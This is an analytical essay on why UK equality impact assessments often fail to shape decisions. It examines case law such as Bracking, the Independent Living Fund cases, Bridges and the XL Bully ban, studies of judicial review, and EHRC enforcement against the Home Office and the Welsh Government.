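An organisation that follows its procedures faithfully may still not achieve their purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice, where people ignore the procedure, from a gap between means and ends, where they follow it but don't achieve its purpose. Suppose Ruth does telephone her 300 tenants and keeps the phone line for anyone over 75. The assessment has informed the decision, so she has not been ticking boxes. But if the council has too few plumbers,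 those tenants may still wait three weeks for a repair.

Bromley and Powell think the gap between means and ends is now the more common of the two. They expect organisations with this problem to become more complex internally, to keep reforming themselves, and to divert resources from their main goals. For equality assessments, this would mean more templates, more training in how to use them and a new review of them every few years, all paid for from the budget that also funds services such as plumbing.

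### Four rival diagnoses

People who want to fix equality assessments usually blame vague rules, weak enforcement, indifferent leaders, or a lack of data and time. In a 2026 statement that Engender published, Scottish equality organisations blamed all of these, after thirteen years of Scotland's specific duties. Each explanation may be partly right, but they predict different things, and some of the predictions fit the evidence better than others.

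**The duty is vague, but clear rules do not seem to be enough to make assessments influence decisions.** Officials must work out what "due regard" means, and Cairns quotes a judge, Mr Justice Sales, who called the wording "very abstract". Yet Wales has the most detailed rules in Great Britain, and reviewers there still found late and thinly researched assessments. Cairns also discusses gender mainstreaming, the practice of checking all policies for their effects on women and men, and calls its failure a universal problem. It failed even in Canada and Sweden, where governments had clear guidelines and strong political support. Her main source for this was a comparison from 2001, so the evidence is old and concerns only gender.

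Some people think vagueness has the opposite effect. The 2013 government review said that uncertainty about the law made public bodies too cautious, because they tried "to rule out every conceivable possibility". Olatokun is unconvinced, and notes that a later House of Lords report called this focus on over-compliance "quite possibly misplaced". The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a council that fears being sued and is unsure what the law requires may well write far too much without finding out nearly enough, which is how Ruth would end up with a polished record.

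**Enforcement is too weak.** If this is the reason, officials should inquire more seriously when they are more likely to face a challenge. That is plausible for Ruth, who has little to fear from a 1% chance of a court case. But American employers faced decades of lawsuits, and many of the policies they adopted in response did little to reduce discrimination, according to research that Krieger and colleagues review. The exceptions included agreements with definite targets and deadlines for hiring and promotion, which someone would hold the employer to. Enforcement seems to work better when the enforcer checks results instead of procedures.

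Bromley and colleagues found something similar when they studied strategic plans, which organisations also often write because somebody else wants them. They interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen non-profit organisations around San Francisco. In 24, a plan existed but had no effect on daily work. The head of a youth centre said of planning, "it's what other people want." In another 49, planning had become routine, although the leaders could not be certain that it helped them achieve their mission. About nine in ten organisations in both groups had started planning partly in response to a new demand or opportunity, such as a funder's requirement. Outside pressure therefore helps to explain why the plans existed, but not why only some organisations used them.

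One possible explanation is that leaders don't care. If so, assessments should matter wherever leaders take equality seriously, and somebody should have wanted each useless one to be useless. Some evidence supports the first prediction. Welsh councils whose chief executives made the duty a priority completed their assessments more consistently. Among the San Francisco organisations, 11 of the 49 that used their plans had leaders who saw planning as a normal part of good management, compared with one of the 24 that did not use theirs. But the other 38 organisations that used their plans did so without such a leader.

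The second prediction fits the evidence less well. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) compared 17 companies, matched by industry and region, that differed in how they put their social responsibility policies into practice. After 359 interviews with executives and outside stakeholders, they concluded that managers do not necessarily intend a gap between policy and practice. It can also develop while an organisation is trying to learn what to do in a complicated situation. Canada and Sweden also fit this diagnosis poorly, because their political leaders did support the policy. A minister's support does not by itself make a £7,400 inquiry worthwhile for the official who has to carry it out.

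**Staff lack data and time.** If this explains box-ticking, better-resourced bodies would write better assessments, and even overstretched officials would make the inquiries that take almost no effort. Lack of money does stop some organisations from carrying out their plans. The leader of an infertility support group told Bromley and colleagues that her organisation could not afford the staff its plan required, so its decisions "were just fantasies". But the economic downturn had affected 79% of the organisations that shelved their plans and 69% of those that used them, which is not a large difference in such small groups. The difference in participation was larger, as 90% of the organisations that used their plans had involved people widely in writing them, compared with 67% of those that shelved them. This doesn't prove that participation was the cause, since a director who intends to use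 a plan has more reason to invite people to help write it.

Two cases count against the prediction about easy inquiries. Orkney's council could easily ask its few British Sign Language users. Ruth's council logs every call to the repairs line, and she could use the log to find out in an hour how many callers are over 75. She is short of time, but her department spent four months choosing the software.

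Ruth's job has a conflict of interest that none of the four diagnoses accounts for. She has to look for problems, and she will suffer if she finds any. This predicts that assessments will change decisions when the findings help the assessor get what they want, as with the Welsh bus interchange, and fail when the findings threaten a saving or a deadline, even if the rules are clear and the leaders care. The record fits this fairly well, particularly on budgets, although the successes are few and nobody chose them to test the idea.

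In the model, vague rules affect q1 and q2, enforcement affects p and L, leaders affect V, and data and time affect C. Doubling the chance of a challenge to 2% would lower the value Ruth must put on a better decision from £7,400 to £6,800. Halving the cost of the inquiry, perhaps by keeping good records about tenants, would lower it to £3,400, and doing both would lower it to £2,800. With other figures, enforcement might matter more than cost. But none of these changes would help the tenants much if Ruth still started after the council had committed to the app.

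## What do the courts require, and what does winning a case change?

Judges review how a public body made its decision, not whether the decision was a good one. Ruth's council could therefore lose in court even if every tenant got on well with the repairs app, and could win even if hundreds of tenants had no way to report a leak. If the tenants won, a rule that Parliament passed in 2015 might still leave the council's decision in place.

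### The Brown and Bracking principles

Most of the present test comes from two cases about services for disabled people. *Brown*, decided in December 2008 under the earlier disability duty, concerned a plan to close an accessible local post office. According to Equally Ours' summary, *R (Brown) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the court held that a public body must know it has the duty and must consider equality rigorously and with an open mind before it decides. A body can comply without mentioning the duty, but it will struggle to prove that it complied if it keeps no records.

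In *Bracking and Others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2013), Lord Justice McCombe listed the rules from *Brown* and later cases, and courts have often cited his list since. Under these rules, the duty falls on the minister personally, so a court will not assume that she knew whatever her officials knew. The officials must inquire rigorously and must not simply tell her what she wants to hear. She must assess the likely harm, and ways of avoiding it, before adopting the policy. She must also consider the aims in the Act, and general sympathy for equality is not enough. If she lacks information she needs, she must get it, often by consulting the people affected. The duty continues after the decision.

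The imaginary council that budgeted for closing its day centre before anyone opened the assessment form would break these rules. Mrs Justice Laing questioned part of the *Bracking* guidance in 2020, but in August that year the Court of Appeal endorsed six of its principles in *Bridges*, the facial recognition case.

Judges call this a test of substance, so a council can fail it even with a complete form, or pass despite a flawed one. In *Aspinall, Pepper & Ors*, a later case about the same fund as *Bracking*, Mrs Justice Andrews (2014) collected several warnings against picking assessments apart. Lord Justice Elias thought it "quite hopeless" to claim a breach just because an assessment had left out some relevant evidence, since lawyers could then challenge almost any decision. Other judges had said that courts were not running a drafting competition, and that officials should not analyse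 every policy as a barrister would in court.

Judges require a minister to consider equality rigorously, but they let her decide how much weight to give it. Parliament required public bodies to have regard to equality, and did not say how much money or inconvenience equality was worth. If judges could redo that calculation, they would be choosing between home care and road repairs in place of people whom voters can remove. So once a minister has properly understood the effects on equality, a court cannot overturn her decision because it would have weighed them differently. A claimant can argue separately that no reasonable minister could have made the decision, but nobody argued that in *Aspinall*.

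Judges also expect less from bodies with less time. In *Adiatu v HM Treasury*, a case about sick pay and the furlough scheme, Bean and Cavanagh (2020) saw force in the Treasury's argument that it needed wide discretion because it had designed its pandemic policies in days. They added that nobody was suggesting those decisions were immune from scrutiny.

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) gives the best judicial defence of a duty that does not guarantee a result. The judges wrote that good procedures tend to produce better-informed and therefore better decisions, and that they make public bodies accountable whatever the outcome. The point about accountability is hard to dispute. The claim about better decisions is a prediction about how officials behave. The judges offered no evidence for it, and the audits in Wales and Scotland give it only modest support.

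### The Independent Living Fund goes to court twice

The Independent Living Fund paid about 18,000 severely disabled people across Britain, typically £450 to £500 a week, according to Andrews. Many used the money to employ personal assistants, who enabled them to live at home, study or work. The government closed the fund to new applicants in 2010. In December 2012 the Minister for Disabled People decided to close it altogether in 2015 and pass the money to English councils and the governments of Scotland and Wales, which could spend it on other things.

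Several users challenged the decision. They lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal on 6 November 2013. All three judges agreed that the minister had not consciously considered the aims in the Equality Act. Legal Action Group's *R (Bracking) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* reports that her officials' papers had not drawn her attention to her legal duties or to the possible harm to disabled people.

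The judges disagreed about whether she had nevertheless understood how serious that harm could be. Lord Justice Elias called the equality assessment "Panglossian", meaning absurdly optimistic, but thought she must have known, because she was the minister for disabled people and had met many of the groups affected. The other two judges would not infer this without better evidence, and they quashed the decision.

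The department had consulted the fund's users, and the court found the consultation lawful because users had been able to say clearly what they feared. But their answers had not properly reached the person making the decision, and collecting more data would not have fixed that.

A new minister took up the question, and a new official, Mary Hipkin, led the advice. Her team reread all the consultation responses and gave the minister samples in the users' own words, which she said "pulled no punches". One user expected to become a prisoner at home. Elderly parents wrote that they could no longer cope without paid carers, and that their adult children would have to go into residential care. The officials told the minister that most users would probably have their funding reduced or changed, and that some expected the effect to be severe.

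He seems to have taken this seriously. He worried that councils would spend the money on something else, and repeatedly asked whether the government could oblige them to spend it on the fund's users. The Treasury opposed this, and officials advised that it could not be done in Scotland and Wales. In January 2014 he asked for a pause to gather more evidence, and considered testing the closure on a few users first. His officials replied that no trial could start before April 2015, and that people's disabilities and councils' policies varied too much to infer much about other users from the results. He dropped the idea, and in March 2014 announced that the fund would close on 30 June 2015.

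The users sued again. They accepted that the minister knew how badly closure could affect an individual, but argued that he had no idea of the scale. Their barrister asked whether 18 people would have to move into residential care, or 18,000. He proposed eight ways to find out, including asking councils how they planned to spend the money.

Andrews dismissed the claim in December 2014 because the minister knew that the effect would be substantial, and the law did not require him to know how many people it would reach. She also thought the proposed inquiries would have been useless. About 110 councils had since answered similar freedom of information requests from members of the public. Around 20 said they would ring-fence the money in some form, about the same number said they would not, and around 70 had not decided.

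Andrews did reject one of the government's arguments, that a minister complies with the duty if he reasonably believes he has enough information. Accepting it would have severely weakened the duty. She held that the court must decide for itself whether the information was adequate.

Even so, the law requires less than a good assessment would provide. In the day centre example, the most useful finding was that 75 people would have nowhere to go. On Andrews's reasoning, councillors who knew only that "many" people would lose a vital service might have complied with the duty, at least if a better figure was hard to get. Andrews was probably right that nobody could have predicted with any precision how many fund users would lose their independence. But a rough range might still have helped a minister deciding how hard to fight the Treasury over ring-fencing.

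The fund closed in June 2015, three months later than the government had originally planned. Apart from the delay, the policy was much the same as the one the fund's users had defeated in court, without the ring-fence. Their win meant that the minister made the new decision knowing how it would affect them.

The second assessment seems to have been more than box-ticking, in that it informed the decision without changing the outcome. Andrews concluded that the minister's care was not window-dressing, and the record supports her, although a determined department could have faked some of it. The minister's staff wrote notes in the margins of his papers, one of which told him to pay "particular consideration" to the harm. They wrote it weeks after their department had lost a case about what a minister had considered, so they surely knew that a judge might read it. Hipkin gave her evidence in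 writing and nobody cross-examined her, which is normal in judicial review. But the department would have had little reason to invent a request for a pause that delayed its own policy, or a search for an alternative that the Treasury disliked.

### Bridges and the duty to find out

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times at public events. Software called AFR Locate compared the faces of people passing the cameras with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If it found a match, it alerted an officer, who looked at both pictures before taking any action. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020) estimates that the police may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of people who were not on a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, once on a Cardiff shopping street.

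The police had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, before the trial began. They headed it "Initial Assessment" and never wrote another. Bridges's lawyers said that it dealt only with direct discrimination and did not consider whether the software might make more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. They complained that the police had never checked for this, but did not allege that it actually happened.

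The High Court thought this had "an air of unreality", since there was no firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed in August 2020. It said the High Court was wrong to expect evidence first, because the duty exists to stop public bodies from overlooking such problems by accident. If public bodies could rely on a lack of evidence, they would have a reason not to look for any.

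The police had some evidence of their own, from a constable who had reviewed 290 alerts and found that 82 were correct and 208 were false. He found that 66% of the alerts for men and 82% of those for women were false, although many of the false alerts for women involved the same two faces on the watchlist. About 98% of the people in both the correct and the false alerts were white. The constable concluded that he had seen no bias.

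His figures could not support that conclusion, because he did not know who had walked past without setting off an alert. Only about three of the 208 false alerts involved people who were not white. If they made up 1.5% of everyone scanned, the software misidentified them roughly as often as it did white people, but if they made up 0.3%, it did so roughly five times as often. The police could not recover the true share, because they had deleted the images of people who did not match, to protect their privacy. The court accepted this, but said that the software might still be biased and that somebody needed to test it.

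The manufacturer would not let anyone do so. An employee stated that the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnicities, but said the details were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias from such a general description. The judges did not decide which of them was right, but noted that the police had obtained the company's statement only after Bridges sued, and had never checked for bias themselves or asked anyone independent to check. The company's secrecy might be understandable, but the police could not hand their own duty to a supplier.

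Having an officer review every match did not help the police's case either. The judges pointed out that people also misidentify faces, and that a safeguard against mistakes did not show that the police had checked the software for bias. Nor were the judges persuaded by the fact that this was only a trial. If anything, they said, a trial is when a public body most needs to gather this kind of information.

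*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) describes the underlying problem as who should have to test a government algorithm and prove whether it discriminates. A passer-by cannot test someone else's software, but after *Bridges*, a claimant in England or Wales can win by showing that the public body did not take reasonable steps to find out whether the software discriminates.

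*Bridges* and *Aspinall* were both about missing information, but the claimants won *Bridges* and lost *Aspinall*. The main difference is that the minister in *Aspinall* had asked whether he could get better evidence and had received a reasonable answer, whereas the police in *Bridges* had not asked. The police also knew less. The minister knew that closure would hurt disabled people but not how many, while the police did not know whether their software was biased at all.

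Bridges also won on privacy, because the force had left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court also found the force's separate data protection impact assessment inadequate, because the police had wrongly assumed when writing it that they were not infringing anyone's privacy rights.

Bridges received a declaration from the Court of Appeal. *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Order* (2020) states that the police had broken the equality duty before and during their use of facial recognition, and leaves each side to pay its own costs. It does not prohibit the technology. The force decided not to appeal, and UK Police Law Blog expected it to be able to use the system again soon, once it had tightened its policies and done adequate assessments.

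### When a breach makes no difference

A court that finds a breach can quash the decision. It can also leave the decision in place and either issue a declaration that the public body broke the law or simply say so in its judgment. In *Hurley and Moore* (2012), a challenge to the decision to let English universities charge up to £9,000 a year, the High Court declared a breach of the equality duty and let the fees stand. In *MA & Others* (2014), a challenge to the cut in housing benefit for tenants with a spare bedroom, the Court of Appeal found no breach. Although the students won, they still faced the policy they had challenged, as did the tenants who lost.

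When the court decided *Hurley and Moore*, judges had discretion over whether to grant a remedy. Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 now requires the High Court to refuse a remedy, in claims filed since 13 April 2015, if it seems "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been "substantially different" without the unlawful conduct. The court may disregard this requirement only for reasons of "exceptional public interest".

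The ban on XL Bully dogs shows how the rule works. After attacks, some fatal, the government made it a crime to own one without an exemption from 1 February 2024. In autumn 2023 officials had given the minister an equality assessment a few sentences long. It said they had considered the letters they had received and knew of no evidence that people with protected characteristics were especially likely to own these dogs. The police made the same mistake in *Bridges*. The High Court found the assessments insufficient in December 2024, and Vet Times (2024) reports that the ruling described them as "perfunctory".

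By then the officials had written a much fuller assessment. In May 2024, almost four months after owning the dogs became a crime, they identified two groups the ban could hurt. An exempted dog had to live at its owner's address for all but 30 days a year, which was difficult for people who needed long medical treatment elsewhere. This rule could also make it harder for women to flee domestic abuse, because many refuges do not accept pets. The officials decided that public safety justified both effects, and ministers did not change the ban. The judge concluded that an adequate assessment in 2023 would very probably have led to the same ban, so she had to refuse a remedy.

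The campaigners appealed, arguing only that there must be an exceptional public interest in correcting an unlawfully made order that can send people to prison. Lord Justice Singh (2025), in *Sophie Coulthard & Anor*, rejected this argument, and the other two judges agreed. He held that no type of case is automatically exceptional, and that an order remains valid until a court sets it aside. Setting this one aside would also have given an undeserved benefit to people convicted in 2025, long after the government had corrected its assessment.

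The courts used to be less forgiving about late assessments. Singh's judgment describes a 2008 case in which ministers had widened the grounds on which staff could physically restrain children in secure training centres, without first writing the race equality assessment the law then required. They completed one a year late, four days before the appeal hearing, and the Court of Appeal quashed the rules. Lord Justice Buxton objected that a document which should have informed the government's decision had become an attempt to validate it, and that its author had needed to reach a particular conclusion to save the rules. By 2016, however, the same court said that judges should not normally quash a decision just to punish lateness if the later assessment was adequate and done in good faith.

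The 2015 rule can reasonably be defended. As Lord Justice Coulson put it in 2020, quashing a decision wastes time and public money if the same decision is highly likely to follow. In hindsight, the Independent Living Fund case fits that description fairly well. But the judges could not have known in 2013 what the new minister would do, and he did look for a way to protect the money. Under the 2015 rule, a court might have had to guess that he would fail.

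The rule also gives officials an incentive to delay the inquiry. A real inquiry costs Ruth £8,000 if she does it before the decision. If she waits until somebody sues, which has a 1% chance of happening, the expected cost is £80. Even if the chance were 20%, it would be £1,600. Leaving aside lawyers' fees, waiting would be far cheaper if a late assessment could always save the decision. It cannot always do so, because a judge may doubt its good faith, or it may reveal something that would have changed the decision. But an official who writes an assessment to defend a policy already in force will be reluctant to find such a problem.

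### Recent cases, and remedies with more effect

Claimants still prove breaches of the duty. 3PB's *Policy for accommodating asylum seekers at ex-RAF base found unlawful* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the High Court found that the Home Secretary had broken the duty in housing male asylum seekers at a remote former air force base in Essex. The four men who sued had seen their mental health deteriorate there, and they needed more than a year of litigation to get the ruling.

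A public body sometimes breaks the duty and still wins its case. Solicitors Journal's *Blackpool Borough Council v Beale* describes a 2026 case in which a council sought an injunction over a site in a conservation area after two families moved caravans onto it. The council had written no equality assessment before issuing an enforcement notice, applying for an interim injunction or deciding to seek a final one. The judge criticised the council for this but granted the injunction.

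Ruth's polished record would be riskier if judges often saw through such documents. The Discrimination Law Association's *DLA Briefings Vol 88* (2026) notes an eviction case in which a county court found that a social landlord had not carried out a genuine equality assessment, but one county court judgment doesn't show how often this happens.

The 2015 rule has not abolished quashing orders. In 2018 a resident of the Foxhill estate in Bath persuaded the High Court to quash planning permission to demolish up to 542 homes, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Judge quashes permission for estate redevelopment over breach of equality duty*. What the residents gained is clearer than what the Independent Living Fund's users gained, because nobody could use that permission to demolish the residents' homes.

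Claimants are in a stronger position if officials had no power to do what they did. CASCAIDr's *MXK & Ors, R (On the application of) v Secretary of State* (2023) describes a case in which border officers repeatedly stopped mothers of young children and questioned them about unpaid NHS bills. An unpublished Home Office policy had wrongly suggested that officers could detain people over such bills, and the High Court found the detentions unlawful. Considering equality more carefully would not have made them lawful.

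Perhaps the most practical remedy for a breach of the equality duty itself came in *DXK -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department (anonymity order)* (2024), a case about accommodation for pregnant women and new mothers seeking asylum. The Home Secretary had not been collecting or monitoring equality statistics on this accommodation. The High Court declared a breach and required him to collect data on it. The ruling does not entitle any of the women to a better room, but officials could use the data to see where they were housing people. Auditors in Wales almost never found this kind of monitoring.

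Somers-Joce and Tomlinson (2025), in *When Are Public Bodies Legally Required to Proactively Collect Data?*, place *DXK* in a developing line of cases in which due regard required a public body to gather new information, not just consider what it already had. But in February 2026 the High Court rejected a bisexual Cameroonian asylum seeker's claim that the Home Office should also keep statistics on how it housed LGBT+ people (Solicitors Journal, *ACN v Secretary of State*).

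## Does enforcement improve decisions or only the paper trail?

A handful of judgments cannot show whether the threat of a lawsuit makes public bodies decide better, but two studies offer broader evidence. One compared councils that were sued often with councils that were sued rarely, and the other drew on lawyers' accounts of what their clients had gained. Both cover judicial reviews of every kind, including planning and prison cases, so they are only indirect evidence about the equality duty.

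### Do councils improve when people sue them?

*Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change* (Platt, Sunkin and Calvo, 2009) studied the 149 English councils responsible for the main local services between 2002 and 2005. It compared the number of judicial reviews filed against each council with the council's official performance rating, from zero to four stars. The average council faced five challenges a year, but some faced none, and one faced 103 in 2002.

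Councils that faced more legal challenges had lower ratings, even after adjusting for population, deprivation and type of council. They also tended to have more complaints made against them to the ombudsman. Having more publicly funded law firms nearby made no clear difference to the number of challenges after adjusting for local population. This suggests that people sue councils mainly because services are poor, not because lawyers are looking for work.

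The researchers also found that, among councils with the same number of legal challenges, those where the number had recently risen had better ratings. They cautiously took this as a sign that a sudden increase in challenges can prompt a council to improve, but accepted that some other change might have caused both the challenges and the improvement.

A little algebra shows a more basic problem. The model gives each council an underlying score, from which it predicts the star rating. If "change" means this year's challenges minus last year's, the part of the score that depends on lawsuits is

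−0.0508 × (this year's challenges) + 0.0316 × (this year's − last year's)

which is the same as

−0.0192 × (this year's challenges) − 0.0316 × (last year's challenges)

Suppose one council faces 5 legal challenges in both years, another goes from 5 to 10, and a third faces 10 in both. The challenges are associated with scores that are lower by 0.25, 0.35 and 0.51 respectively. The council whose challenges doubled does better than the one that stayed at 10, but worse than the one that stayed at 5. The result is therefore equally consistent with challenges having no effect and badly run councils attracting them year after year. It also doesn't rule out that challenges harm services by using up money, although Platt and colleagues thought it did.

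The researchers' 42 interviews, mostly with council officers, show more about the effects of a judgment. In 2003 a court ruled that Hillingdon council, in west London, owed more support to young people who had arrived in Britain as asylum seekers without their parents. Many councils responded by listing these young people under the correct section of the law without giving them much more help. The councils said central government had not provided the money.

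The other judgment, in 2005, criticised Caerphilly council in Wales for failing a young person who had left a young offender institution, and explained in detail what councils had to do. Staff found it harsh and took a long time to see it as useful, but they eventually credited it with more robust care plans. Welsh councils held a major conference in 2006 to learn from it. The Caerphilly staff could change how they planned a teenager's care, whereas the councils affected by the Hillingdon ruling needed money they did not have. A council without the money can easily correct its files without changing the service.

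### What claimants gain

*The Value and Effects of Judicial Review* (Bondy, Platt and Sunkin, 2015) covers 502 cases in England and Wales that reached a final hearing between July 2010 and February 2012. Claimants' solicitors were sent questionnaires in 407 of these cases and returned 198. The claimants had won at least partly in 95 of the 198 cases, and in 75 of those the solicitors reported a tangible benefit, such as keeping a service or receiving compensation. Solicitors also reported a tangible benefit in 41 of the 103 cases that the claimants lost.

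The researchers then looked at what public bodies did after a court had struck down a decision. In the 34 cases where they knew the final outcome, the public body made a new decision in the claimant's favour in 30 and repeated its original decision in four. The new decisions included a larger care budget, a fresh inquest into a death in custody and a prisoner's release.

This is good evidence against the common belief that public bodies usually correct the paperwork and then make the same decision again, though it comes mainly from the winning side's lawyers. In another nine cases, the public body had not yet made a new decision. Even if all nine had gone against the claimant, 30 of the 43 cases, or about 70%, would still have ended well for claimants.

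Equality cases may achieve less than the 43 cases as a whole. Many of the 43 were about immigration, community care or prisons, where an official can often put things right for one person without changing a policy. By contrast, to satisfy the users of the Independent Living Fund, the minister would have had to keep paying about 18,000 people. In two of the four cases where the public body repeated its decision, it did so after complying with the equality duties. Nobody can calculate a success rate for equality cases without knowing how many of the 30 successes involved equality, but equality cases make up a noticeable share of the failures.

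A decision that favours the claimant is not always a better one. Suppose a council with a fixed budget for respite care gives ten more hours a week to a woman who sued, and takes them from two families who did not. She has gained from going to court, but whether the council has become fairer depends on how much the other families needed the help.

### Defensive documents

Critics of the equality duty say that public bodies mostly learn from lawsuits to protect themselves. Andrew Dinsmore made this case in the Fairness and Meritocracy Commission's *The Public Sector Services Test* (2026), which he wrote for the leader of the Conservative Party. He argued that nobody can know in advance what the duty requires, so public bodies avoid anything that might lead to a lawsuit. His example was a chief constable who wrongly thought the duty required her to let officers march in Pride parades.

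Dinsmore reviewed 70 cases from a list of about 100 that the legal publisher Practical Law considers significant. He left out lower-court cases and those under the older equality laws. Most claimants were individuals. He reported that courts had frequently quashed decisions, though he did not say how often. In a footnote, he warned against generalising from these cases to the whole public sector.

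That warning matters because a publisher's list of significant cases omits routine cases and settled ones, and it cannot show what share of public decisions are challenged. It does not support Dinsmore's description, in the main text, of a "tidal wave" of legal challenges.

Dinsmore also thought that a public body that has lost in court will probably change its decision to appease the person who sued. He did not follow up any of the 70 cases, but figures from Bondy and colleagues suggest that this often happens after judicial review in general. He regarded such changes as a fault, because the duty is supposed to govern only how a public body decides. But if he is right that they happen, enforcement changes decisions as well as the paper trail.

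Both sides could cite an example from the interviews that Bondy and colleagues conducted. A council won a case about cuts to community care but still dropped some of the cuts. It rewrote its equality template and trained decision-makers and report writers. It told the researchers that it would "rather go too far and do too much" than face accusations of wasting resources. The new template could easily have been defensive paperwork, but dropping some of the cuts let some residents keep their services.

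A lawyer who regularly defended public bodies gave a similarly mixed account. Asked whether these bodies were improving their work or just guarding against lawsuits, the lawyer said they were doing both and did try to find better evidence. The lawyer also said most public bodies that disliked a ruling would do only what they absolutely had to.

Both claims therefore seem to be true, sometimes of the same council. Lawsuits make officials look harder when a claimant or judge identifies a specific gap in their inquiries that they can afford to fix, as in Caerphilly. When the remedy is expensive, officials have more reason to improve the document instead, and the American employment cases suggest this can work.

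Lawsuits also come late. Conley (2016) argued in her review that the duty loses much of its power to prevent harm if civil society groups can do little except go to court. For example, a disability charity could tell a council in March which bus stops its members cannot reach. If the council does not have to listen until somebody sues in October, it may already have signed a contract.

Interest groups brought only 14 of the 502 cases that Bondy and colleagues collected. Such groups may lack the money to sue, and a court can turn away a group whose interest in the subject is too general. In 2019 a House of Commons committee recommended shifting the burden of enforcing equality law from individuals to the EHRC, because suing takes more money and legal knowledge than most people have.

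### What the regulator can do

Under section 31 of the Equality Act 2006, the EHRC can assess how far a public body has complied with the duty, even if nobody has sued. It can also make recommendations, which the body must take into account but need not follow.

If the EHRC thinks a body has broken the duty, it can issue a compliance notice under section 32, requiring the body to comply and to explain the steps it is taking. If the body still does not comply, the EHRC can ask a court to order it to. Alternatively, the EHRC and the body can make a binding agreement under section 23, in which the body promises to carry out an action plan. The EHRC can go to court if the body breaks its promise. None of these powers allows the EHRC to cancel a decision, which only a court can do.

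### The Treasury's 2010 Spending Review

The EHRC's first assessment of a major UK government exercise followed a failed lawsuit. Mr Justice Ouseley rejected a challenge to the government's June 2010 emergency budget and said the EHRC was better placed to analyse the spending plans. In November the EHRC announced that it would assess the Spending Review, which the Treasury had published in October with large cuts.

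The EHRC's *Making fair financial decisions* examined nine measures in detail and found that six complied fully with the race, disability and sex equality duties then in force. One of the six was a plan to stop paying disabled people in care homes the mobility part of their benefit. The EHRC assessed how ministers had reached their decisions, and most of the measures had not yet taken full effect.

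It could not decide whether the other three complied. Before the government announced a cap on household benefits, Treasury ministers seem to have had no analysis of its effects on women and men. The advice they received on cutting a subsidy for bus operators left out the possible effect on disabled people, and the information on replacing an allowance for students did not mention ethnicity, disability or sex.

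The Treasury replied that it had considered equality in every decision it was responsible for, and that other departments were responsible for the rest. This may have been partly true, because departments would settle many of the details later. But a department that has already lost the money can say that the Treasury made the real choice. If both arguments are accepted, nobody has to consider equality when it could make the most difference.

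The EHRC accepted that ministers had tried to comply, and took no formal action. It recommended that the government adopt a common method for predicting effects on equality and make one part of government responsible for adding up the effects of future budgets. These proposals were sensible, because Treasury officials could not add up effects that nobody had measured. But the assessment did not change the three doubtful decisions.

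### The Home Office and the "hostile environment"

The EHRC was much more critical of the Home Office, the department responsible for immigration. The department's "hostile environment" policies required people to produce documents proving their right to use various services. The policies badly harmed members of the Windrush generation, who had come to Britain legally from the Caribbean and other Commonwealth countries decades earlier, and many of whom had never needed such documents before.

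The EHRC used its section 31 powers to assess how the Home Office had developed and monitored these policies between 2014 and 2018. The department supplied over 130 pieces of evidence, including advice to ministers and recordings of meetings. The EHRC could therefore examine the decisions themselves, which an auditor reading only the finished assessments could not have done.

The EHRC's *Home Office failed to comply with equality law* (2020) announced the results on 25 November 2020. (Dinsmore's paper gives the year as 2010, apparently by mistake.) Officials had repeatedly ignored or played down the harm, and often considered equality too late to influence the decision. They had made little effort to talk to people who represented the Windrush generation, even after the harm began to emerge. The department had also misunderstood the equality duty's exceptions for immigration.

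The EHRC gave the Home Office advice before the final report. According to *Progress on Hostile Environment legal assessment* (2020), the EHRC wrote to the department in September about the main areas it wanted improved, while the department was preparing its response to a separate independent review of the Windrush scandal. A regulator can give early advice more easily than a judge, who normally has to wait until the end of a case.

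In April 2021 the Home Office signed a binding agreement with a two-year action plan (EHRC, *Home Office signs legal agreement to improve practices following Windrush*, 2021). The department promised to look for evidence from affected groups, understand its equality data and teach its staff about the duty. EIN, an immigration law information service, noted that the agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check the department's progress against the full text.

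The EHRC ended the agreement in April 2024. By then the Home Office had introduced training on the duty for all staff, made senior officials responsible for compliance and improved its advice to ministers. But it had missed the 31 March deadline for some other work, including changes to how it used evidence from affected groups when making decisions. Those changes were probably the most important part of the plan, because officials can complete a training course and still ignore what people tell them. The EHRC announced in February 2025 that the department had finished everything and that the recommendations were "now fully embedded".

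Court rulings from the same period suggest a less complete recovery. One of the agreement's aims was better use of equality data, but in 2024 the Home Secretary lost the case about missing statistics on housing for pregnant asylum seekers. The case about the former air force base in Essex began while the agreement was still in force, and the court ruled on it a month after the EHRC's announcement.

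These rulings show that completing an action plan is weak evidence of better decisions. They do not prove that the agreement failed, because a large department will sometimes lose in court even if it is improving. The EHRC's announcements describe training, advice and management, but name no policy that the Home Office changed because of the agreement. A better test would compare similar immigration proposals from before and after 2021 on what ministers knew about the likely harm and how often they chose an alternative.

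Dinsmore thought it reasonable to credit challenges such as the EHRC's with helping to change the hostile environment policy. They may have helped, but the independent review had already severely criticised the Home Office. The EHRC's *Public Sector Equality Duty assessment of hostile environment policies* (2020) acknowledged that the department had accepted all the review's recommendations and published its reform plans two months before the EHRC reported.

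### Five years to an agreement in Wales

The Welsh Government wrote the most detailed equality regulations in Great Britain and then broke them. Local Government Lawyer's *Welsh Government enters legally binding agreement with watchdog following equality compliance failures* reports that the EHRC first wrote to the government about its compliance in 2020. Regular discussions followed, but the EHRC took no formal action.

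Then two claimants, known as RLQ and SLQ, challenged a decision to stop funding free school meals. In January 2024 the Welsh Government conceded that it had not shown due regard to equality in that decision. The EHRC offered the government a binding agreement that July, and announced the result on 21 November 2025, five years after the first letter.

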